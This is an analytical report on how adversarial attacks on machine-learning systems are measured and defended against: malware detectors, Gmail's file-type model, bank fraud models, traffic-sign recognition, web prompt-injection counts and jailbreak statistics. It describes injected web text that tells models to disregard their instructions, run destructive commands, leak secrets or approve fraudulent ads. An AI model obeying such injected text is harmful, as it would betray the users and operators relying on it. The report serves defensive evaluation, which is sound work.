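Google's deployed defence borrows from the encryption standard AES. It divides the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks and scrambles each block with a secret key, and the model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. Normal AES repeats its scrambling operation at least ten times, which would leave no pattern to learn from. Google's defence uses one round, which leaves enough of a pattern for the model to learn, but an attacker without the key can't reproduce the model's input.

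To test this, the researchers trained 512 substitute models with different keys and searched for changes that fooled all of them. Even when it changed 50 bytes, the attack fooled the private model only 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. One round has little effect on accuracy, but further rounds reduce it significantly.

The 50 bytes measure the attacker's effort and aren't a real limit, since most common formats have room for more than 1,000 free bytes. An attacker who steals the key, or who can test a very large number of files on Gmail itself, could still succeed. Nasr and colleagues wanted Magika to no longer be the weakest part of the system, a sensible goal when other scanners also check the files.

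### Malware that has to keep working

Android malware detectors often describe an app by a list of yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests. An attacker can't flip these entries freely, because changing them means editing the app, and removing a permission may break the malware. McFadden and colleagues therefore let the attacker only add code, from a set of 3,143 pieces taken from harmless apps, each with a known effect on the features.

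They adversarially trained seven detectors over 15 rounds, using one of two attacks, REPLICANT or the older APG. REPLICANT learns a general strategy by reinforcement learning, while APG adds the piece that seems to help most at each step. The table gives the average attack success rate after training, for attackers who could see the detector's scores and query it without limit.

| Attack used in training | ASR, REPLICANT | ASR, APG |
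|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

The results behind these averages vary widely. One detector trained on REPLICANT's attacks still missed 51.2% of APG's. Another, trained on APG's attacks, missed only 7.8% of those but 77.4% of REPLICANT's. McFadden and colleagues think REPLICANT is better for training because it tries many different combinations while it learns, whereas APG keeps making similar choices. For the weak agents in the PIPETTE comparison, He and colleagues suggested the same explanation.

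The protection depended heavily on knowing which pieces of code the attacker could use. When the researchers trained detectors with only half of the pieces, REPLICANT's success rate was 8.7% when it used the same half and 91.3% when it used all of them. This is probably the most important result for a real malware filter, because an operator can't list every piece of harmless code that an attacker might find.

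Training on unrealistic attacks can waste effort. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, studied a Windows malware detector that converts each program into an image. They attacked the image with PGD and the program with MalGuise, which rewrites the program without changing what it does. MalGuise had access to the detector's score and up to 240 search steps per file.

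| Adversarial training | ASR, PGD (ε = 8) | ASR, MalGuise | Unaltered malware detected | Hours per monthly update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| PGD, ε = 2 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| PGD, ε = 8 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, recent malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, old and recent malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

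PGD's 100% success rate overstates the threat, because PGD can change nearly every byte and the resulting program would almost certainly not run. Training against PGD with the larger budget lowered detection by 13 points and gave no clear protection against MalGuise, the realistic attack. Training on MalGuise's versions of recent malware more than halved the attack's success rate with almost no loss of detection. Adding old malware improved robustness by two more points but made the detector nearly useless.

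MalGuise's success rates may be lower than they would be for typical malware, because Li and colleagues attacked only malware that every model detected, which was the easiest to recognise. They did this to compare all the models on the same files. Success also depends heavily on the detector's design. The same attack succeeded over 90% of the time against another detector, which reads raw bytes.

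### Rules between the fields of a bank record

An altered financial record must still be possible, just as an altered program must still work. Suppose a record lists a customer's smallest payment as €20 and the average as €50. An attack that treats the fields as independent might raise the smallest payment to €60 and leave the average alone, producing an impossible record because the smallest payment can't exceed the average. Counting this as a successful attack understates the model's robustness, but discarding it without looking for a valid alternative may overstate it.

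In *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems*, a thesis written with the Luxembourg bank BGL BNP Paribas, Simonetto (2024) developed attacks that obey the rules for a valid record. The strongest, CAA, first follows gradients and then searches for further changes, and it succeeds only if the final record is valid. For models with ordinary training, robustness to attacks that ignored the rules didn't predict robustness to attacks that obeyed them.

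*TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) also uses this attack as the standard test in its public benchmark of more than 200 models. Its five tasks cover credit applications, phishing addresses, botnet traffic, malware and the survival of intensive-care patients. The number of rules ranges from 7 for malware to 360 for botnet traffic.

The benchmark tests adversarial training with and without synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones. Most come from generative models, but one simple method mixes the fields of two real records from the same class. Half of each training batch is synthetic, and the attack alters some real and some synthetic records. The table shows the robust accuracy of five network designs on credit applications that the model should reject.

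| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 7.9% | 70.3% | 78.5% |
| RLN | 0.0% | 63.0% | 64.3% |
| VIME | 2.4% | 10.4% | 76.8% |
| STG | 53.6% | 12.1% | 81.2% |
| TabNet | 0.4% | 0.0% | 100% |

Synthetic data improved the results of adversarial training in 18 of 20 combinations of network and task, excluding the malware task, whose models were already robust. However, the last column shows the best of six ways to make synthetic data, chosen by the same score that the table reports. The 100% is also suspicious, because the score counts only applications that should be rejected, so a model that rejects every application would score 100%.

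Simonetto then repeated the experiment on about 1.1 million of the bank's records. For the RLN network, adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked records that should be rejected from 43.3% to 75.5%. Overall quality without an attack barely changed, with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers, going from 0.418 to 0.415. In the thesis's conclusion, Simonetto credits the improvement to adversarial training and synthetic data together, but the 75.5% comes from adversarial training alone, and adding synthetic data gave 74.8%.

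Other networks behaved differently on the bank's records. STG already scored 73.0% after ordinary training. Adversarial training raised this to 77.4%, and adding synthetic data cut it to 39.2%, although synthetic data had greatly helped the same network on the public credit data. Adversarial training left TabNet catching fewer than 1% of the records it should have rejected, even without an attack. A bank therefore has to compare training methods on its own data rather than rely on a public benchmark.

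### Detectors that go out of date

Malware and ordinary software both keep changing, so a detector's training data become less like the software it has to classify. This is called drift. In Li and colleagues' Windows data, 27% to 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared the month before. People can check only a small part of the new software. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google Play and that an average company can review 80 samples a day.

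Drift also helps attackers. Against a detector without adversarial training, REPLICANT's average success rate rose from 78.7% on malware from the year after the detector's training data to 95.4% on malware from two years after that. McFadden and colleagues compared five ways to maintain a detector over three years. Monthly updates used 400 newly labelled apps. The F1 score ranges from 0 to 100 and is high only if the detector catches most malware and raises few false alarms.

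| Maintenance | Average F1 without attack | ASR, attacker knows the model | ASR, 20 queries, verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training once | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training once, then monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Adversarial training in every update | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Ordinary updates gradually undid the adversarial training, presumably because the new examples contained no attacks. A detector that was robust when tested can therefore become much weaker after routine updates. Including new attacks in every update prevented this.

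The lowest attack success rates overstate the detectors' robustness, because the attackers learned their strategy at the start and never adjusted it to the later detectors. When REPLICANT could train against the hardened detectors, it succeeded 9.9% of the time. Adversarial training also lowered the average F1 score in the first month from 80.4 to 74.8.

Banks may not be able to update a model so quickly. BGL BNP Paribas has found that without maintenance, its system deteriorates so much that it needs a complete redesign every year. But the bank can't label new records immediately, and every new model has to pass checks that are partly manual. Simonetto modelled this as a delay of 10 days for labels and 28 days for deployment, so a model's newest training data is at least 38 days old when the model goes into service. Tests that ignored these delays overestimated the benefit of retraining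 and made the wrong retraining strategies look best. The tests covered ordinary drift, but the deployment delay would also give an attacker four weeks to exploit a weakness after the bank had trained a fix.

### Traffic signs and a car's memory

Researchers have often fooled sign-recognition models with printed stickers. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether this works on cars that people can buy. They chose three published attacks designed to hide a sign from the camera. The cars' software is secret, so they prepared the stickers using two public models. They then drove four cars from popular brands past altered stop signs and speed-limit signs. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to show the sign to the driver when it should have.

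Of 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, which both used the stop sign and the same car, succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had mostly tested transfer between research models. The attack with the best published rate, 89.8%, fooled none of the cars. Poor reproduction of the attacks probably doesn't explain the low success rate, because the researchers' versions worked about as well on research models as the originals, or better.

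One likely reason for the failures is that cars store the signs they detect. Wang and colleagues showed each car an unaltered sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted to the sign. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work during the whole approach, since the car stores the sign after a single correct detection. An attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign has to work only once.

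If the approach has m stages and the attack fools the model at stage i with probability p_i, the chances of success are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i, \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-p_i).$$

If an attack has a 50% chance of success at each of five stages, hiding a sign works 3% of the time because it must succeed at every stage, while faking one works 97% of the time because it needs to succeed only once. Applying the hiding calculation to tests on six research models reduced the average success rate of the three hiding attacks from 39.1% to 12.6%.

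The formulas assume that the stages are independent, but they probably aren't, because a sticker that fools the camera at 20 metres is more likely to fool it at 15. Real hiding attacks may therefore work more often than the formulas predict. Memory also can't be the whole explanation, because the one car that didn't remember signs resisted every attack, while the car that failed did remember them. The makers may use better models, but Wang and colleagues couldn't inspect them.

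The tests took place in bright sunshine at 5 miles per hour. Three failed runs are weak evidence that an attack never works, since they are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%. An attacker who bought the same car could adjust the stickers until they worked. The researchers didn't test fake signs on the cars, although their analysis suggests these are the greater danger.

### What the cases have in common

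| Case | Attacker in the test | What the attacker could change | Effect of the surrounding system | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Had the model's weights, later only substitutes | Bytes that don't affect how the file works | File-name rules limited the attack, but misrouting bypassed a specialised scanner | Tried and dropped |
| Android malware | Knew the detector | Could add harmless code | Not tested | Effective against known kinds of change |
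| Windows malware | Saw the detector's scores | Could rewrite the program but not its behaviour | Not tested | Helped when the training attacks were realistic |
| Bank records | Knew the model | Fields, within the rules | People inspect suspicious payments, and checks delay fixes | Worked well for some networks and badly for others |
| Traffic signs | Had only public models | Stickers on the sign | Memory makes signs harder to hide and easier to fake | Unknown |

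The system around a classifier can make attacks easier or harder. Gmail's designers added file-type routing to improve detection, but it let attackers bypass the best scanner. Carmakers probably designed the memory to make the display useful to drivers, and it also protects against attacks that hide signs. A robustness score for the classifier alone would not have reflected either effect.

Google had a good alternative to adversarial training because the main danger came from attackers practising on a public copy. A secret key makes that practice much less useful. The key would help less against someone who can query the product itself many times. Adversarial training was clearly useful in the malware experiments, which assume attackers have that kind of access, as long as the training attacks resembled the real ones.

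Gmail's delivery of one malicious PDF showed that the later stages don't always catch a misrouted file. But a single case can't show how often such attacks happen or how much harm they do, which also depends on the base rate. A single case also can't separate causes. The four cars differ in their cameras, models and software, so nobody can tell which difference protected three of them.

Published cases may also be unrepresentative. Google approved the Gmail paper after its engineers had fixed the problem, and a company with a weakness it can't fix has less reason to allow publication. The carmakers remain anonymous, so drivers can't find out whose stop-sign detector is vulnerable.

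## Surveys of practitioners and observations of real attacks

A case study can show that an attack works on a product, but an operator also needs to know how often anyone attempts one. Some researchers ask practitioners what has happened to their models and how they defend them, while others search web pages and security data for real attacks.

### How organisations defend their models

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Asked which attack would hurt most, ten organisations chose poisoning (tampering with the training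 data) and two chose adversarial examples, the attack that adversarial training is meant to stop.

Many of the security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries were already protected, and some organisations expected their cloud provider to supply robust models. Of the 28 organisations, 22 worked in fields with good reasons to take security seriously, such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, so other organisations were probably even less prepared in 2020.

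*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, of whom 24 (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems. Six of the 24 described data breaches, four described other security incidents such as botnets, and nine gave no description or one too vague to classify. Only five (3.6% of the sample) described attacks on machine learning. Three of these were evasion, but two of the three concerned image-recognition errors in self-driving cars that the respondents doubted were deliberate. The one clear case of evasion involved job seekers who spammed a hiring system to find out what worked.

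Another case came up in an answer about a different threat, the theft of information about training data. One respondent described users who tested comments against the company's spam and abuse filters and told each other what they learned, which is an adaptive attack done by hand. People may therefore leave real attacks out of a survey because they don't think of them as attacks on machine learning. They may also worry about attacks that don't exist. Grosse and colleagues included a made-up threat as a check, and some respondents rated it highly relevant, although it scored well below the real threats overall.

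Respondents also reported how many of seven general protections their organisation had, such as documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response. Those who had seen an incident or expected one reported more protections. Incidents may prompt organisations to add protections, but those with better monitoring will also notice more incidents.

Respondents who considered evasion irrelevant mostly said that an attacker couldn't reach their input data, that evasion didn't apply to their use of AI, or that nobody would bother. They may have been right. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that concern is low because companies give outsiders little access to their models. That explanation doesn't apply to an AI agent that reads email, because anyone can send it a message.

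No large recent survey seems to have measured how many organisations use adversarial training. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed only 12 professionals, recruited partly at a 2023 conference. Those who had studied security were more concerned about attacks, while having studied machine learning made no clear difference. With so few people and six comparisons of this kind, the result is only suggestive.

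*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) examined the code and records of 157 open-source agent projects rather than relying on developers' own accounts. Testing and safeguards were common, but they covered the agents' workflows unevenly. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) found that practitioners often struggle to decide whether an attack has worked. The same prompt can succeed once and then fail, and a single response can contain both harmful and harmless parts. Companies that test for attacks may therefore count successes differently.

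### Attacks on classifiers outside the laboratory

*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese et al., 2023) examines the gap between research attacks and what attackers have a reason to do, including what an attack costs them. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) examines the same gap from a company's side and collects eight of the best-known "real-world" cases, mostly from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE.

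Only one of the eight was a known theft, in which criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face-recognition check and issued fraudulent invoices worth $77 million. Raff and colleagues think fingerprints or in-person registration would have been a better remedy than a more robust model. Most of the other cases were demonstrations by researchers or weaknesses reported to the company. In one of these, adding harmless-looking text to malicious files got them past the antivirus product Cylance. Raff and colleagues recommended robust machine learning most clearly in this case, because anyone could buy the product and study it at home.

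Eight chosen cases can't provide an attack rate. Raff and colleagues also excluded attacks carried out entirely by people, such as when users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist posts in 2016. That was reasonable for a study of automated attacks, but an operator who wants to know about harm should count manual attacks too, especially since anyone can write a prompt injection without knowing machine learning.

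### Prompt injections on the open web

The most careful count of prompt injections comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, in four steps:

1. They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as ways of telling a model to disregard its instructions.
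2. A program searched 1.2 billion web addresses for these phrases and found 27,860 matches.
3. The researchers grouped similar matches and removed tutorials, news articles and other text that only discusses prompt injection. They counted every match in a page's headers, the technical information sent before the page itself, as genuine.
4. Two reviewers divided the cases between them, and the team cross-checked 200 from each.

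This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices, brought the total to 15,387 injections. Those results don't help estimate the rate, because the researchers searched only for pages with injections.

In the Common Crawl data, site operators had placed 81% of the injections on their own pages, often to keep AI programs from copying the content or to detect automated visitors. The most common wording was an instruction to output random numbers. In the full collection, about 1,500 injections promoted a product, website or person, 157 contained destructive or similar commands, and 13 were attempts to extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions.

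Khodayari and colleagues then ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Smaller models followed the injections up to 8% of the time when the page was reduced to plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. These rates are for crude, untargeted injections and a simple task, so they don't contradict the much higher success rates in adaptive tests.

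In April 2026, Google reported on a search of several monthly snapshots of the same archive. It also began by searching for known phrases, then used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each passage and had people review the results. Google mostly found pranks, attempts to influence AI summaries or search results, and attempts to keep AI agents away. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete files, but Google saw little sign of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

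The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, it would triple in a year. Google gives no totals, so the rise is hard to interpret. It could easily be chance if the number went from 50 to 66, but not if it went from 5,000 to 6,600.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed injections in the company's own security data. It found more dangerous intentions than Khodayari and colleagues did: 14.2% of the injections were meant to destroy data, compared with about 1% in the closest category of the earlier count. Unit 42 also reported what it believes is the first real attempt to get a fraudulent advertisement past an AI reviewer. The page contained 24 versions of the injection, hidden in different ways. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against an ad-checking system in use.

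| Source | Where the researchers looked | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Half of one Common Crawl snapshot | About 1 page in 124,000 | Misses unfamiliar wording |
| Google | Several Common Crawl snapshots | Malicious injections up 32% in three months | No totals |
| Unit 42 | Palo Alto Networks' security data | 14.2% aimed to destroy data | No totals |

The shares of destructive injections probably differ because the teams looked in different places. A security company's data is likely to contain more suspicious sites than a general archive. None of the three counts covers private email or shared documents, where an attacker can target a particular user. Google also notes that Common Crawl leaves out most social media.

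This may explain why another source gives a more worrying impression. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) cites Microsoft's Security Response Center as saying that indirect prompt injection is one of the most common techniques in real incidents. Microsoft handles incidents at companies whose agents can read internal mail and files. The paper doesn't give the number of incidents, so readers can't calculate a base rate from the statement.

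### Vulnerability reports against shipped agents

Independent researchers also find weaknesses in products and report them to the developer. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google uses these reports to protect Gemini in products such as Gmail and Docs. Google pays outsiders for new attacks and invites some of them to attack features before release. Its staff reproduce each attack, check whether it is new, and add it to a catalogue that also includes attacks from Google's red teams and public sources. A program then generates variants of these attacks. Google uses the variants to retrain its filters and Gemini, and keeps some for testing.

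This is adversarial training that starts partly from attacks found by outsiders, so it depends less on what Google's own red-teamers can think of. Google measures the effect of a defence by running simulated attacks on its products with the defence on and then off. Gavish writes that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often, with no loss of efficiency in ordinary use, but doesn't give success rates or the number of reports.

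Readers could infer little about criminals even from a published number. Researchers look for weaknesses where a company offers rewards, and they stop once they have demonstrated one. A rise in reports can result simply from higher rewards.

### Is robust training worth its cost?

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies don't yet need robust models, because attacks are rare and robust models make more ordinary mistakes. Their cost model resembles the break-even calculation for CIFAR-10, but it lets attacks cost more than ordinary errors. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model and z the accuracy lost by making it robust. A share p of inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while attacks on the robust model succeed only as often as it makes ordinary mistakes. The two models then cost the same when

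$$c_a\,p\,(A-z) = c_n\,(1-p)\,z.$$

The left side is what the robust model saves by stopping attacks, and the right side is what its extra mistakes cost. If both kinds of error cost the same, the equation reduces to p = z/A. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and the robust model loses five percentage points, the two break even when 5.3% of inputs are attacks. That rate would be very unusual for most companies.

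Raff and colleagues acknowledge that a successful attack often does more harm than an ordinary error. If it does 100 times as much, the break-even point falls sharply, to 0.056%, or one input in 1,800. The assumption about how well the robust model resists attack matters much less than this difference in harm. If the model stopped only 74% of attacks, roughly the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the break-even point would rise to about one input in 1,500.

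Raff and colleagues also count the extra cost of training. They write that robust training can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, far above the Alan Turing Institute's estimate of 2 to 10 times. Training is also largely a one-off cost that a company can spread over every prediction the model makes. Over a billion predictions, an extra $1 million adds a tenth of a cent to each.

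The case against robust models depends mainly on how often attacks happen and how much each one costs, and Raff and colleagues didn't measure either. They rated each type of attack by their own judgement, and considered evasion realistic when the attacker has limited knowledge of the model. They recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. They advise everyone else to consider cheaper protections first, such as requiring a credit card to open an account, adding simple rules around the model, and retraining regularly so that old attacks stop working.

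Some of these protections are clearly sensible, such as Google's secret key for the file-type model in Gmail, an alternative that requires few resources. Regular retraining looks less promising, because monthly updates without adversarial training did little to stop attacks in the Android experiments by McFadden and colleagues.

The main reply is that attack methods spread and become cheap, so a low attack rate today is a poor predictor of next year's rate. Google expects this to happen with prompt injection, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to automate their work. Raff and colleagues partly agree. They write that attacks on the model will eventually become the easiest option as companies improve their other security, and recommend that companies include robustness in long-term plans.

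The web counts support Raff and colleagues' claim about the present attack rate. An agent that reads 50 random pages a day would encounter an injection about once in seven years. A company running 10,000 such agents would see about four a day, but nearly all would be pranks or attempts to protect content. Only ten pages in the whole collection contained injections meant to extract secrets. Even if all ten came from Common Crawl, the company's agents would encounter one about every eight months, and most models would probably not follow it. But real agents don't choose pages at random, and an attacker can place an injection where a particular agent will find it.

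People also appear to copy injections from each other, since 54 templates account for 95% of those that Khodayari and colleagues found. So far they have mostly copied crude ones. But both Common Crawl studies used pages collected no later than February 2026, and in August Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. A good tool would let people without much skill use the adaptive methods that have broken many defences in tests.

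Under the cost model, adversarial training is also easier to justify for agents than for classifiers. Several newer training methods barely change an agent's performance on ordinary tasks, so z is close to zero and even a very low attack rate can justify the training. The developer also pays for the training once for all its customers. Raff and colleagues' argument is strongest for a company that trains its own classifier, would lose several points of accuracy, and has little that an attacker would want.

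### No sustained trials in 289 studies

If robust training saved money in practice, long trials in working systems should show it. The closest thing to a systematic search for such trials covers a related technique, the generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one neural network produces artificial data, and a second is trained to distinguish that data from real data while the first is trained to fool it. Security researchers use GANs to create examples of rare attacks, to detect unusual activity, and sometimes to produce attacks for adversarial training.

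Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity*, reviewed publications on these defences. The current version covers January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 289 publications. The reviewers graded each one by the most realistic test it reported:

| Strongest test | Publications |
|---|---|
| One dataset, offline | 131 |
| Offline with stronger controls | 15 |
| New data, later data or unfamiliar attacks | 108 |
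| Realistic test system or measured running costs | 35 |
| Sustained use in real operations | 0 |

To reach the top grade, a defence had to be evaluated over a sustained period in a real or pilot operation. Suitable evidence included results on continuously arriving data, the number of alerts that staff had to handle, or how the system recovered from failures. Replaying old company data or showing a fast response in the laboratory didn't count. The standard is demanding but fair, because operators need this information. The definition doesn't say how long "sustained" is, but the exact length hardly matters because there were no candidates for the grade.

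The count of zero may miss some operational trials, because the reviewers couldn't get the full text of 410 of the 718 reports they sought. They also warn that companies may use these defences without publishing anything about them. The finding covers only published evidence and doesn't show that the defences fail in practice.

It also contains little about adversarial training specifically. Only 21 of the 289 publications were mainly about making a model more robust to attack, while 200 were about detecting threats. About two thirds didn't specify a threat. Google and OpenAI train their agents adversarially, but neither has published a long-term comparison of incidents with and without this training.

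### Attacks that nobody counts

A successful attack on a classifier often leaves no trace. If a malware filter marks a malicious file as harmless, the log entry looks the same as one for any harmless file, and the company finds out only if someone later links the damage to that decision. Surveys and security data therefore tend to miss the attacks that worked best. The web counts also miss attackers who avoid known phrases, because both Google and Khodayari et al. started from such phrases.

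Raff and colleagues recommend that companies have experts check a random sample of the model's decisions. If 3,000 checks find no attack, the true share of attacks is probably below 0.1%. The break-even point in the earlier example was lower, at one input in 1,800. Ruling out that rate would take about 5,400 checks without an attack, and it would work only if the experts could recognise attacks.

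Companies also have little reason to publicise the attacks they detect. In interviews by Kumar and colleagues, three government organisations didn't give a usable answer about how they secure their models, and one person declined to take the survey by Grosse and colleagues because of confidentiality.

The people who do answer aren't typical either. Grosse and colleagues recruited many respondents by direct message, first from their own contacts and then from online groups, including one for a robustness-testing toolkit. Nine people declined after seeing the questionnaire because they felt they knew too little or the topic didn't concern them. Both facts suggest that practitioners in general know less about these attacks than the survey indicates. The effect on the number of reported attacks is harder to predict, because informed respondents are better at noticing attacks but may also work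 at better-protected companies.

Security companies have an interest in making the threat look serious. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against prompt injection, so when its research team, Unit 42, says it knows of no successful attack on an ad-checking system, that is more believable than the team's general claim that attackers are now "actively" using prompt injection as a weapon.

Finally, the attack rate depends on the defences already in place. Attackers may leave a well-protected product alone because they expect to fail, so its operator will record few attacks. If the operator concludes that the protection is unnecessary and removes it, the attack rate may rise.

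## How to check a robustness claim before relying on it

A robustness claim can be true and still be of little use to an operator, because the vendor may have tested against a weaker attacker than the operator faces, on different data, or on only one part of the product. The procedure below works for classifiers and for AI agents. The order of the steps matters because testing against the wrong attacker, for example, makes every later measurement much less useful.

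### Eight steps

1. **Write the claim in full.** Name the product version, what the attacker can see and change, the number of attempts per case, the failure rate and the cost in ordinary use. Ask the vendor for counts as well as percentages, since "99%" could come from 100 cases or 10,000.
2. **Match the threat model to the operator's.** List who can put text or files in front of the system, what they would gain, and whether they can practise on a copy. If they are stronger than the attacker in the vendor's test, expect a higher failure rate than the vendor's.
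3. **Compare with the baseline model.** Run the same attacks and the same ordinary tasks on a comparable model without adversarial training, a comparison that papers often leave out, as VanillaBench showed. If the baseline already resists 98% of the attacks, a score of 99% owes little to adversarial training.
4. **Use static, adaptive and held-out attacks.** Static attacks are cheap, and a product that fails them needs no further testing. Passing them proves little, since Gemini 2.5 and most of the 12 defences retested in 2025 did far worse against adaptive attacks. The Alan Turing Institute also recommends attacks that the developer didn't use in training. Report the worst result as well as the average, because Talluri measured a gap of 23.5 percentage points between the two for leading image models.
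5. **Report each important class separately.** A good average can hide a high failure rate on payments or on a new malware family.
6. **Audit the test labels and the automatic grader.** Have people recheck a sample of the labels and of the grader's decisions.
7. **Test the whole system.** Switch on the filters, permission limits and confirmation requests that users will have, and tell the testers about them. Count actual harm, false alarms and unfinished tasks.
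8. **Repeat after every change.** A new model version, tool or filter threshold can make an old result worthless, and so can routine retraining, as it did for Android malware detectors.

### What a perfect test result proves

Suppose a tester makes n independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has a chance q of success, the probability of such a result is (1 − q)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of q at which this probability falls to 5%:

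$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 attempts the limit is 0.99%, so a product with a perfect record could still fail about once in 100 attempts. If one of the 300 attempts succeeds, the limit rises to about 1.6%. The calculation applies separately to each kind of task, so an operator who wants a 1% limit for each of ten kinds needs 3,000 attempts.

The attempts also have to be independent. If the 300 attempts are ten tries at each of 30 tasks, and each task either always fails or never does, nine of the ten tries add no information. The test then amounts to 30 observations, and up to 9.5% of tasks could be vulnerable. Ten rewordings of one attack create the same problem. An adaptive search that makes 800 attempts on one case should count as one observation, because each attempt builds on the last.

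Even with independent attempts, the limit covers only attacks like the tester's.

### How the risk grows with more attempts

An attacker who makes k independent attempts, each with probability q of success, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. At q = 1% and k = 100, this is about 63%. An attacker who makes 100 attempts might therefore have a better than even chance of success against a product that withstood all 300 test attempts. To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate per attempt must be at most 0.051%, and a tester would need about 5,800 attempts without a success to establish this.

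The answer changes if the failures are concentrated. Suppose an attack always works on one case in 100 and never works on the other 99. The average success rate is again 1% per attempt, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen case succeeds is still only 1%.

Real systems usually lie somewhere in between. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each case its own chance of failure, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The average chance is α/(α + β). For large N, the share of cases that fail within N tries is approximately

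$$\text{ASR}(N) \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small α means that many cases almost never fail, so the success rate grows slowly. The table compares three systems with the same single-attempt rate. The middle row uses α = 0.1, β = 9.9 and the exact version of the formula.

| Where the weakness lies | 1 try | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
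|---|---|---|---|
| Every case is equally vulnerable | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Some cases are much more vulnerable than others | 1% | 22% | 37% |
| One case in 100 always fails, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A tester can estimate α by trying each of many cases a moderate number of times, then extrapolate. If 20% of cases fail within 100 tries and α is 0.4, the predicted rate for 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.8 × (100/1,000)^0.4, or 68%. In jailbreak experiments by Feng and colleagues, such predictions were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for a simpler method. The model assumes independent tries, so an attacker who learns from each response will probably do better than predicted.

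The last row of the table is reassuring only if the attacker can't choose the case. If the one vulnerable case is a change to a supplier's bank details, a thief will attack that one. An operator therefore needs the result for each case.

### When two success rates are comparable

Vendors often claim that their system has a lower attack success rate than a competitor's or an earlier version. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for such a comparison. The two rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and each must do so accurately.

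Their main example of the first condition is an earlier study of Llama 2, a 2023 model. The study reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The first method generated 392 responses per request and submitted the most harmful-looking one for grading, while the second had one response graded per request. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time, so the reported rates can't establish which method is better.

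Chouldechova and colleagues sent a smaller Llama 2 model harmful requests with no jailbreak at all, 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers very random. At least one answer was judged harmful for 83% of the requests. Another study reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, though with a different grader. Much of the success credited to jailbreaks may therefore come from repeated attempts.

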